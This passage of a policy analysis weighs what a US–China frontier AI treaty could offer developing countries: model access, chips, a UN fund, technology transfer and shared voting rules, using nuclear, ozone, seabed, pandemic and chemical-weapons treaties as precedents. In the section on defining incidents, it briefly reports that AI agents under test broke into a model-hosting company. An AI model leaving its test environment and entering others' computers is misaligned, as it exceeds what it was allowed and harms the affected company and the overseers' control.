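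| Copies of model weights | Loss of access, and part of the leaders' advantage | Sales and control | Large, because nobody can recall a copy |
| Shared computing centres | Unequal effects of the duties | Billions of dollars | Small if inspectors can see what runs there |
| Chips | Loss of access, and unequal effects | Leverage over buyers | Moderate, and less with inspection |
| Technology transfer | Unequal effects | Companies' secrets | Large for training methods, smaller for safety tests |
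| A fund | Unequal effects, through compensation | Billions of dollars | Depends on what it buys |
| Training | Exclusion, in part | Millions of dollars | Very small |

### Using a model and holding a copy

American companies already want customers in Jakarta and Lagos, so guaranteeing those customers access to frontier models would cost little money. But the US government would give up the power to cut them off, which it used in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for foreigners. A guarantee with a broad national security exception would have permitted that order, so it would give customers very little protection.

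A better clause would let a government withdraw a model abroad only if it also withdrew the model at home. The United States could still withdraw a dangerous model, but not from foreign users alone. American officials would object, with some justification, that they can prosecute an American who misuses a model but often cannot prosecute someone overseas.

A country gains more from a copy of an AI model's weights than from access to the model as a service. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Patients who could pay the Chamberlens benefited from the forceps, but other surgeons could not make them. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers copy its three-point seat belt without royalties.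 Like the Chamberlens' patients, customers of a closed AI model can use the technology but cannot reproduce it.

Unlike secrecy about forceps, which only did harm, secrecy about model weights can also prevent harm, because a developer can enforce its safeguards only while it runs the model itself. Three Indian writers in The Telegraph India therefore want separate norms for weights, datasets and online access to models instead of blanket bans on openness.

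There are compromises between the two. Developers could release weights after a delay, once defenders had used the model to fix the flaws it could find, but a model that can help make a pathogen would still be dangerous two years later. A developer could also put an encrypted copy of the model in a guarded data centre in Nairobi, where Kenyan ministries could use it even if they lost access to American servers. However, few American companies would trust another government's guards with their most valuable file.

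Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base it on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of knowledge, and global economic justice. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, so a treaty could satisfy it with cheap, reliable services and still leave Indonesia out of every decision. They also concede that the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that in most cases AI is not yet necessary to meet them. The human rights argument is therefore much stronger for supporting a clinic in Lusaka than a frontier laboratory in Bangalore.

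### Computing centres, chips and skills

Civil society groups want more lasting access than a subscription provides. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes a joint statement to the Geneva Dialogue by two coalitions, one of 45 organisations and the other of 26. They call for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It would be a network of research centres with a central hub, rather than a single large laboratory, and would be open to researchers from developing countries. According to Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026), the coalitions argue that a few corporations control the world's computing infrastructure and that even open models often depend on closed systems for hosting and distribution.

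Shared centres would fit a limit on frontier AI fairly well, because inspectors could see what ran on them. They would also give engineers from poorer countries practice with large systems. However, the host government could shut a centre down, so members would be safer with several sites in different countries.

Better access to chips would cost the drafters even less, since the buyers would pay. If China accepted the same limit, verified by inspection, American officials would have less reason to fear that chips sold to Malaysia would end up being used by Chinese companies, though they would still want to stay ahead of China. They would also start to worry that someone might use a large uninspected cluster to break the limit. The obvious bargain is to allow chip sales to countries that accept inspection. This would help Malaysia, Brazil and the UAE, but not countries that cannot afford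 the chips.

Know-how is harder to give away because companies own most of it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for a "controllable and secure" mechanism to move algorithms, computing power and data to countries that are behind, and proposes special funds and bonds. Providers can keep control of computing power they share, but not of algorithms, and better training methods would undermine a cap on compute. Testing methods are safer to share, except for the few that show how to get dangerous answers out of a model. Access to testing methods would also let Kenya check a proposed threshold for itself.

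Training is the cheapest concession to fund. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) suggests mentorships for new policymakers, money for joint research, and materials in several languages. The *South Asian Herald* (2026) reports that UN members have also agreed to form a network for exchanges on building AI capacity. These schemes would address the complaint about exclusion only if the people they trained later took part in deciding the rules.

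The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of AI models and tools that anyone may use, said much the same, while another thought the main benefit was ownership.

### What three billion dollars would buy

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The request excluded compulsory contributions. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion.

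The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and connections and hardly any experts to those that develop leading models. The fund would mainly help the lowest tier acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models over two to four years. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres, in New Delhi in February 2026, set the target at $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He had earlier promised consultations on setting up the fund, according to the United Nations, but in July the South Centre still called it "proposed".

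The $3 billion is small beside private investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The $3 billion is about 0.4 per cent of that.

An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $3 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. If half the money went to buildings, power, networks and staff, which is a guess but probably close, the rest would buy 48,000. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the United Nations counts as vulnerable (the least developed, the landlocked and the small islands), that would be about 520 chips each.

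A country with 520 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. That would be plenty for universities and for adapting open models to local languages. Matching the leader's run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would take the country about 30 years, while all 48,000 chips in one building could do it in four months. The same money could therefore give 92 countries a modest start or one shared laboratory near the frontier, though most proposed caps would forbid the laboratory to train at that level.

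The fund is designed to relieve need, so it would not compensate the countries that a cap would hold back most. Malawi would likely benefit, while India would probably not qualify.

Raising the money would also be difficult. One option in Guterres's report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion. The report compares this with the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments required airlines to collect that charge, whereas a platform could stop donating if its earnings fell.

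Some voluntary funds raise a lot. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. By contrast, the fund for climate loss and damage set aside $342 million for its first round, in which 119 countries requested about $2.8 billion, according to FRLD (2026), the fund's secretariat. AI may attract donors more easily than climate damage. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, including about $400 million each for education and health care and $100 million for farming, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, which relays an Associated Press report. The pledge equals a third of the UN target, but the foundation will choose the projects.

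Debt relief could free up more money for AI without new cash from creditors. Guterres's report suggests that creditors cancel debts if the debtor invests the same amount in AI. China is well placed to offer this because it is the largest government lender to many poor countries. A government struggling to pay its teachers might still prefer debt relief without the requirement to invest in AI.

### Nuclear help without a guarantee

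Article IV of the NPT promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, and as a result the IAEA has helped well over a hundred countries treat cancer, breed crops, control pests and train scientists. For countries that never wanted a reactor, this was probably the most useful part of the treaty.

The IAEA's technical cooperation was a weak reward for joining the NPT. The agency pays for inspections from its members' mandatory dues, but relies on voluntary contributions for most technical cooperation. Developing countries have asked for decades for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". Countries can also receive the agency's help without joining the NPT, as Pakistan has.

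Exporters kept the more valuable technology under their own control. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige any company to sell a reactor, and Iran, a party to the treaty since 1970, could not get its West German supplier to finish the plant at Bushehr after the 1979 revolution. Western governments had reasons to distrust Iran, which later turned out to have hidden nuclear work from inspectors. The case still shows that a general right to technology does little for a buyer when the supplier judges whether the buyer deserves it.

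Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. No member ever received any such benefits, because the explosions proved to be a dirty and impractical way to dig canals. Similarly, a promise of access to today's best AI models could be nearly worthless in ten years if it did not cover their successors.

### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

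The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with developing countries more successfully. At first it offered them only extra time to comply. A developing country could delay the controls by ten years if it kept its use of the listed chemicals below 0.3 kilograms per person, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*.

China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They still used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted, but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. Even the permitted 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed the two countries together to use about half as much as the whole world did in the mid-1980s. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without China and India, which gave the two countries far more leverage than most developing countries have over frontier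 AI.

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund for the costs of compliance. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors would add up to $80 million if more large developing countries joined. According to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat document, the revised text also asked members to transfer substitutes and related technology "under fair and most favourable conditions". China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

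The timing suggests that the fund helped persuade China and India to join, but it was not the only incentive. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and chemical companies had begun to sell substitutes. China and India might eventually have joined without the fund, though probably later and with more complaints.

The fund had eight years to help developing countries prepare before the first controls on their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals, took effect in 1999. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had approved $4.49 billion in projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported 144 developing countries, which have phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals. Scientists traced new emissions of one CFC to eastern China in 2019, but compliance was still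 better than under most environmental treaties.

Because the money paid for compliance, most of it went to countries that used large amounts of the chemicals. Countries that used little received about $350 million, less than a tenth of what the others got. An AI fund that worked the same way would pay India, Brazil and perhaps the UAE for giving up frontier training, and pay Malawi almost nothing. That would be the reverse of Guterres's plan. If the drafters wanted both India and Malawi to join, they would need separate money for compensating countries and for helping those in need.

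The 1990 amendment also lets a developing country notify the secretariat if it cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived, according to the treaty text on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website. The members must then consider the case at their next meeting. Until they decide, nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against that country, though its obligations continue.

Even this model has weakened recently. Members set the fund's budget every three years after an expert panel estimates what developing countries need, according to the Multilateral Fund. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set the 2024–2026 budget at $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions. During the 2023 budget talks, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, EnviroNews Nigeria (2023) reported. The United States later argued repeatedly that the total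 had been too high, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years. Only $360 million of it is new money, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The experts had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. Donors paid most reliably while their own voters were afraid of the ozone hole, and an AI fund might also depend on voters' fear.

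Another important weakness of the comparison with AI is that frontier AI has no harmless substitute, whereas CFCs did. A factory in Pune that stopped using CFCs received machines for the substitute, so sharing the technology made everyone safer. With frontier AI, some of the know-how that would compensate India for accepting a limit is the same know-how that the limit is meant to contain.

### A seabed duty that never applied

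In the 1970s many governments expected companies to make large profits mining metals from the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international mining company, the Enterprise, to share in the profits. Private miners had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair and reasonable commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. They owed the same duty to developing countries that wanted to mine certain reserved areas.

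President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention and objected to this clause in particular. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Eleven years later the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries that had no mining technology to transfer.

A further agreement in July 1994 cancelled the clause before the convention took effect that November. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the seabed authority could ask miners to cooperate, with protection for their intellectual property. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. The United States has not joined, although the agreement met most of its original objections.

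Developing countries thus traded a strong duty to transfer technology for a weaker promise from governments that would join the treaty. The trade was sensible, because the duty had no effect on companies whose governments stayed out. Developing countries also lost less than they had feared, since commercial seabed mining did not develop as governments had expected and the Enterprise has mined nothing.

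The South Centre's request for mandatory transfer of AI technology resembles the 1982 clause on seabed mining, while the 2024 UN resolutions, with their "mutually agreed terms", are closer to the 1994 text. Unlike seabed mining technology, AI is already valuable, so American companies would probably fight a compulsory clause even harder. However, if the United States and China wrote the treaty, the governments of the main technology owners would at least be parties to it from the start. Developing countries could then ask for a narrow duty, such as transferring testing tools, with a public fund to pay the owners.

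### Vaccines in return for viruses

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025, sets out a more direct exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, with at least half of that share donated. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

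WHO member states have still not agreed on rules for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. In July 2026 the main dispute was over whether companies would have to sign enforceable contracts before using the material, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developed countries wanted to allow anonymous access to the genetic sequences. A developing country would then have to hand over a virus's genetic code with no way to find out who had used it or to claim a share of the vaccine.

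By September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In mid-November they promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States had left the WHO in January 2026.

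Developing countries do have one safeguard. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that governments cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, so no country has to share a virus under the treaty before the terms for vaccines are settled. But this also means that two years after the agreement's adoption, the world may still have neither the virus sharing nor the vaccine access it was meant to provide. An AI safety treaty that waited this long for its benefits clause could lose its purpose if the technology advanced faster than the negotiations.

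Rich countries negotiate over pathogens because they need samples from other countries. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a scheme for pandemic influenza in which manufacturers sign contracts promising part of their output. AI developers do not depend on Indonesia in the same way. The South Centre wants states to treat training data as a "sovereign resource" and share in the proceeds, which would give developing countries something similar to withhold. But developers have already copied much of the useful text on the internet, which Indonesia cannot take back.

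### Making the promise hard to break

A treaty's promise of benefits is weaker if the parties that own the technology receive their own benefits first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse other countries would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke an agreement. A country that had accepted a cap would struggle to retaliate, particularly if it relied on that party's models.

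It would help if the two powers each owed a fixed share, calculated from national income or from the amount of advanced computing in their territory. The treaty could let them pay partly in chips. Guterres's report describes a way to spend pledged money before donors pay it. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi signed legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds against them, and Gavi could spend the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. The same method could pay for AI centres before any limit took effect, but it would not work for a fund that depended on annual gifts, because it needs binding pledges.

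Delivering the concessions before obligations begin would add little risk in most countries. Kenya, for example, is years away from reaching any likely cap, so it could receive a computing centre and trained inspectors long before the cap restrained it. However, the grace period should not exempt everyone outside the United States and China, because a developer could then avoid the rules by renting a large data centre in the Gulf. Setting a fixed date for delivery and applying strict rules to large clusters from the beginning would prevent this.

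The Montreal remedy is harder to apply to AI. A country that used CFCs for another year did a little more damage to the ozone layer, whereas one dangerous training run might do irreversible harm. Countries that did not receive promised chips could more safely be excused from lesser duties, such as fees or routine reports. The agreement could also penalise a country that broke its promise, for example by suspending its right to approve new licences or to export models to other members. The United States and China would resist such a clause, and whether the agreement included it would be a good sign of how seriously they meant the promise.

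Benefits that the giver cannot take back need less enforcement. Chips in Accra and engineers who know how to use them would remain after a change of government in Washington, though the chips would age and some of the engineers might move abroad. Published model weights are even harder to withdraw, but they are also the concession most likely to spread dangerous capabilities. Guaranteed use of a supervised service is much safer, but it depends most on the provider's continued goodwill. A reasonable package would therefore combine open models that testers had judged safe, some computing power in the recipient country, and a supervised service for the most capable systems.

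The United States seems unlikely to pay for all of this through the United Nations. At the Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He might object less to benefits that American companies could sell. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that sharing AI resources may appeal to leading states seeking a larger share of the world market. A guarantee of discounted American cloud services would fit that aim, but it would also make the countries that accepted it more dependent on American suppliers.

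## Concessions on equal duties and shared decisions

A country could receive chips, a computing centre and a guaranteed service under a treaty and still have to obey a limit that the United States and China could change without asking it. To address that, the two countries would have to change the rules, either by accepting the same duties as everyone else or by sharing the decisions. Either change would cost them much less money than a fund, but they would give up more control, which they probably value more than the money.

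### A treaty that India joined at the start

India refused to sign the NPT and the test ban because it considered them unequal, yet it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in January 1993. In his article against the NPT, Singh presented India's membership in the convention as part of its commitment to "universal, and nondiscriminatory" disarmament. Pakistan also signed, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control*.

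The convention imposes the same duties on every member, with no equivalent of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. Each member promises never to develop, acquire or keep chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any it owns, as FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, explains. By 2021 the convention had 193 members, slightly more than the NPT.

The United States had tried to keep an exemption. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of American chemical weapons within eight years of the treaty taking effect, but wanted to keep the rest until every state able to make such weapons had joined. Critics objected that this would create another treaty with two classes of members. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991, and negotiators finished the text the following year.

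States had equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not all of them met those duties on time. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, 11 years after the last deadline the treaty allowed. India had declared jointly with Pakistan in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but it admitted to a stockpile in 1997 and had destroyed it by 2009.

Equal duties probably made it easier for India to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but India also gave up little, because chemical weapons are of limited use to a country that can build nuclear ones. Equal duties were not enough for Egypt, which still refuses to join while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Frontier AI is worth far more to India than chemical weapons were, so an equal limit on AI would remove India's best argument for refusing, but India might still refuse.

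The convention did not bring equal access to technology either. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western exporting countries, has coordinated export controls on chemicals and equipment since 1985. It kept applying them to fellow members of the convention after the convention took effect, and developing countries complained for years that this was discriminatory. India joined the group in 2018.

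### Old models, first inspections and an end date

A ceiling that also applied to American and Chinese developers would answer most of the complaint about unequal duties. Models already above the ceiling are a harder problem because deleting them is impractical. The drafters could let owners run such a model for a fixed number of years but forbid them to use it to train a successor. Developers often train new models on the output of old ones, so the ban would close one way of passing on a lead. The fixed term would give a ministry in Jakarta that rented the old model time to replace it.

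Who has to comply first also matters. Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention put more of the inspection burden on states that had the weapons. Its inspectors spent most of their early years at sites where states were storing or destroying weapons, and those states generally have to pay for the inspections.

An AI treaty could do something similar by opening the largest clusters of chips to inspectors first, wherever they are. Most of this computing power is in the United States and China, so inspectors would begin mainly there, even though the rule named neither country. They would also reach Abu Dhabi early. The treaty could delay smaller countries' duties until inspectors had confirmed that the United States and China were complying. If either cheated in the first year, Kenya's duties would not begin, and Kenya would not need to win a vote to delay them.

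An expiry date would give the weaker members something to bargain with, which the NPT's members gave up in 1995. But if a cap lapses unless members renew it, any group large enough to block renewal could restart the race, and that group might be the leaders and their allies. The length of the term also matters. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower under a common ceiling, the follower would still trail by a factor of 11 after two years but would have caught up before the fifth.

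A better design would keep the cap in force and let only the leaders' privileges expire. The right to run old models, or an initial council of two countries, could end after five years unless the other members voted to extend it. The United States and China would then have to ask for that vote, which would give them a reason to deliver the promised chips and money beforehand. The chemical convention needs no such clause because it gives nobody a privilege, but it requires a review at least about every five years that takes account of new technology.

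### Twelve countries in Washington

The founding of the IAEA shows when outsiders can still change a text written by the leading powers. The United States drafted a statute with seven other countries and asked the Soviet Union for comments in July 1955, as Mayhew recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). The next month it sent the draft to 84 governments, and 40 replied. Twelve countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, revised the draft in Washington in 1956 before a conference of 86 states met in New York that autumn.

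The dispute was mainly about the Board of Governors, which runs the agency between annual meetings. The American draft gave it 16 members, ten chosen for their nuclear materials or technical help and six elected. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". Denmark, although a rich country, also feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status".

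The twelve countries enlarged the Board to 23 members and divided the world into eight regions, which were close to a list India had proposed. Each region would have a seat for its most advanced nuclear country. India, which had attacked the privileges of advanced countries, obtained the South Asian seat as the most advanced in its region.

The 86 states in New York changed much less. Liberia asked for a separate African region, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. Both proposals failed. A South African delegate later explained that the twelve had agreed to defend their compromise. A place in a small drafting group on AI would therefore give Brazil or Kenya much more influence than a speech at the closing conference.

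### Seats by skill and seats by election

Giving seats to the most advanced country in each region seems sensible for a technical agency, but it put apartheid South Africa in the seat for Africa and the Middle East until 1977. Other African governments relied on an unwritten understanding that their region would win a second, elected seat, but Morocco lost the first election, in 1957. Mayhew quotes the South African delegate as saying that this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

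In 1961 the members agreed to guarantee the region three elected seats, but the change took effect only in 1963. In the meantime Ghana and Tunisia attended the Board without a vote, which a few Board members called "second-class membership".

Later attempts went more slowly. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to share out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research ability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor would work. In 1999 the members approved an increase from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force in 2026 because too few governments have ratified it. Developing countries would be unwise to accept a US–China council on the promise of seats later.

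Once a country is on the Board, its vote is equal to any other, and no member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, according to the statute as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974).

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* combines skill and election differently. Each region nominates members to the 41-seat Executive Council for two-year terms. As a rule, 16 seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions, but the treaty does not name those countries. In 2023, members voted Russia off the council for the first time and elected Ukraine, according to FDD (2024).

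Important decisions need 28 of the 41 votes. Africa, Asia and Latin America have 26 seats, so even if they all agreed they would need two votes from elsewhere. The Western and Eastern European groups have the other 15, one more than they need to block a decision. These blocs only roughly match the South and the North, since Japan and South Korea sit with Asia. This division forces the two sides to bargain without giving any country a veto.

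### Equal halves on the ozone committee

The Montreal Protocol balances developing and rich countries more explicitly. Under the 1987 rule, members could tighten controls on a chemical by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. The large consumers, mostly rich countries, could therefore block any change. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the amendment that also created the ozone fund, replaced the consumption test. A two-thirds vote must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

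The committee that runs the fund works the same way. UNEP's *Annex V* gives seven seats to developing countries and seven to the rest, and the two groups take turns chairing it. If all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a spending decision, but neither the largest donor nor the largest recipient can block one alone.

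China is in the developing half. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/19* lists it for a one-year term alongside Argentina, Bahrain, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo, while the United States is grouped with six other rich countries. The system has helped spend billions of dollars over more than three decades. But members are supposed to vote only when consensus fails, and they have rarely if ever needed to, so nobody knows how well the formula would work in a bitter dispute.

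### Who could block a new threshold

Suppose an AI treaty has 140 developing countries, including China, and 50 other states as members, roughly the proportions in the Montreal Protocol. Someone proposes lowering the cap on training compute from 5×10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and every member votes.

If each of the 190 members has one vote and a change needs a two-thirds majority, it passes with 127 votes and fails if 64 members oppose it. The 50 richer countries could not block a change even if they all voted together, and the developing countries could pass one without any of their votes. The United States and China would have one vote each.

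With a double majority, the proposal would also need 71 of the 140 developing countries and 26 of the 50 richer ones. Any 25 of the richer countries could block it. The European Union's 27 members could do this alone, while the United States would need 24 allies.

| Rule for changing the cap | Who could block it | The United States alone? | China alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | Any 64 members | No | No |
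| Two-thirds, with a majority in each group | Any 64 members, or 25 of the richer 50 | No | No |
| Two-thirds, with at least half of the world's computing power | Any 64 members, or the United States | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds, with the consent of every state that has frontier developers | Any 64 members, or either leader | Yes | Yes |

The third rule applies the ozone treaty's original test to AI. If the United States still has more than half of the world's computing power, this rule would give only the United States a veto, which China would hardly accept. Both governments would probably prefer the last rule.

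The double majority gives developing countries no extra protection if all of them vote. They would need 70 votes to keep a proposal from winning a majority in their own group, but only 64 to defeat it under the two-thirds rule. The double majority protects the richer countries, which are the smaller group.

A double majority starts to protect developing countries when many of them are absent, which is likely, given how many governments missed the UN's vote on the Scientific Panel. If 70 developing countries and all 50 richer ones voted on the cap, the richer countries could reach two-thirds with the support of only 30 developing countries. Under a double majority, they would need 36, a majority of the 70.

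A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries would depend less on attendance, and its members could hire experts. But China, as a developing country, would hold one of the seven seats meant for countries that did not draft the rules. China would need only three other members to block a decision, and several possible members owe it money. The other developing countries would do better if China and the United States both sat with the developed countries, but China would resist any text that stopped treating it as a developing country.

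### What counts as an incident

The drafters could share control over the definitions sooner than they could share votes, and they would give up less by doing so. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories of September's call for controls cited this breach, and the UN's Scientific Panel said it had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune.

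Such a case might or might not have to be reported, depending on how a reportable incident was defined. The channel the United States proposed in September was for incidents with national-security consequences, and a break-in at a private company might not qualify. It would qualify if governments had to report any AI system that left its test environment and entered someone else's computers. A third definition could be based on the harm done, so that an attack on a hospital in Nairobi counted as much as one on a hospital in Boston. Kenya would have good reason to prefer either of the last two definitions, as long as it also received the reports.

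None of this requires American or Chinese secrets. The two governments could publish a draft definition, invite comments as the United States did on the IAEA's statute in 1955, and test the wording on past cases. India could contribute straight away, as could any country with a competent computer-emergency team.

Decisions about a capability threshold are harder to share because some test questions are themselves dangerous. Governments could still debate which abilities should count, how much help to an attacker is too much, and who checks the results. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) want to open the international bodies that write technical standards to more participants from poorer countries, which they think would make the standards more legitimate. These bodies would be better suited to choosing testing methods than to setting the threshold,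 because engineers can compare tests, but how much risk to accept is a political choice.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials would worry that a wider membership would lead to more leaks. A chemical inspector can learn something useful from a factory, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have taken the whole product. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its organisation to inspect as unintrusively as possible and protect confidential information, and the organisation's staff may not take instructions from any government. Congress still wanted more protection, and in 1998 it passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

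Keeping inspection separate from voting can reduce the risk. Inspectors would see the code and report whether a training run had broken the cap. Council members would see only the report, so India could vote on the size of an American model without having a copy of it. Secrecy is a stronger objection to the bilateral plan, in which American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's data centres, because OpenAI would probably worry more about a Chinese inspector than a Brazilian one.

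Speed is a more serious problem. The Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice to members of a proposed change to its controls, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. If training methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier estimate, developers could need only about 58 per cent as much compute for the same capability by the time members vote. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first amended its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, when it had been in effect for 22 years, according to GKToday's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

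Kerry and colleagues go further, arguing that any central body would be premature and too slow for AI. They prefer many overlapping networks of governments, companies and experts, on the model of the internet, which has no central government. Networks can share warnings quickly, and if one fails another may work. But they are poorly suited to enforcing a single cap, because a developer could choose the network with the loosest cap. Kerry and colleagues also wrote in February 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

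Members could avoid much of the delay by delegating. Changes to the ozone controls bind every member without a new round of ratification, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes. An AI treaty could let a technical panel adjust the cap within a range members approved in advance, and require a double majority to go outside it. The panel should have to publish its reasons so that experts in other countries can check them.

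In an emergency, officials could act first and ask for approval afterwards. The chemical convention has a similar rule for surprise inspections, which any member can demand. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to block it, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The council has 12 hours to decide, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The 30-day emergency powers in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could work similarly, lapsing unless both groups of members confirmed them. However, no member has ever demanded such an inspection, so the best precedent for a fast procedure is untested.

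Washington could also ask why Malawi, which has no frontier developer, should help decide what a company in Texas may train. Malawi would share the danger if the training went wrong, and under a double majority no single state would have a veto. A stronger objection is that sixty-four governments might refuse to lower a dangerous cap until someone paid them. The emergency procedure would limit that risk, as would keeping the money in a separate fund with fixed contributions.

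The United States and China would still lose some votes. In 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave its organisation the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, despite Russian opposition, according to GKToday. Russia remained a member. The United States and China would be less likely to stay in an AI treaty if other members outvoted them on something they considered vital, and the cap would be useless without them. A voting rule can't make a great power obey, so it could only oblige the two countries to persuade others or break the rules openly.

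No voting formula would overcome Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation". The United States has accepted the chemical convention and the ozone committee for decades without a veto or a guaranteed seat in either, but the stakes for its economy were much smaller than they are with AI. Even at the IAEA, it resisted enlarging the Board to 44 members in 1987, citing slower consensus, higher costs and difficulties with scheduling.

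China would find it harder to refuse in public, given what it has said at the United Nations. It would probably object more to inspections and to a cap that left it permanently second. It might also support seats for developing countries, expecting to influence many of those who held them.

The United States and China have a stronger case for talking alone about military AI. Kerry and colleagues point out that no wider agreement is possible unless those two agree first. Other states could reasonably let them settle how to keep humans in control of American and Chinese weapons, while insisting on a share in writing the rules for civilian AI.

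### Which complaints would remain

The complaint about exclusion is the easiest to address. Doing so would take a drafting group of about twelve countries, a published definition of an incident, and a committee with equal halves. The drafting group matters most. Its few places cannot satisfy 191 governments, but African states would resent the arrangement less if they could choose their own representatives, which the IAEA's rule on advanced countries did not let them do.

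A vote on the rules would not by itself resolve the complaint about unequal duties, because a majority can approve an unequal treaty, as the UN General Assembly did in 1968 when it endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same cap for everyone, an end date for old models and early inspection of the largest clusters would make the duties equal, but would not remove the leaders' existing advantages in chips, data and staff.

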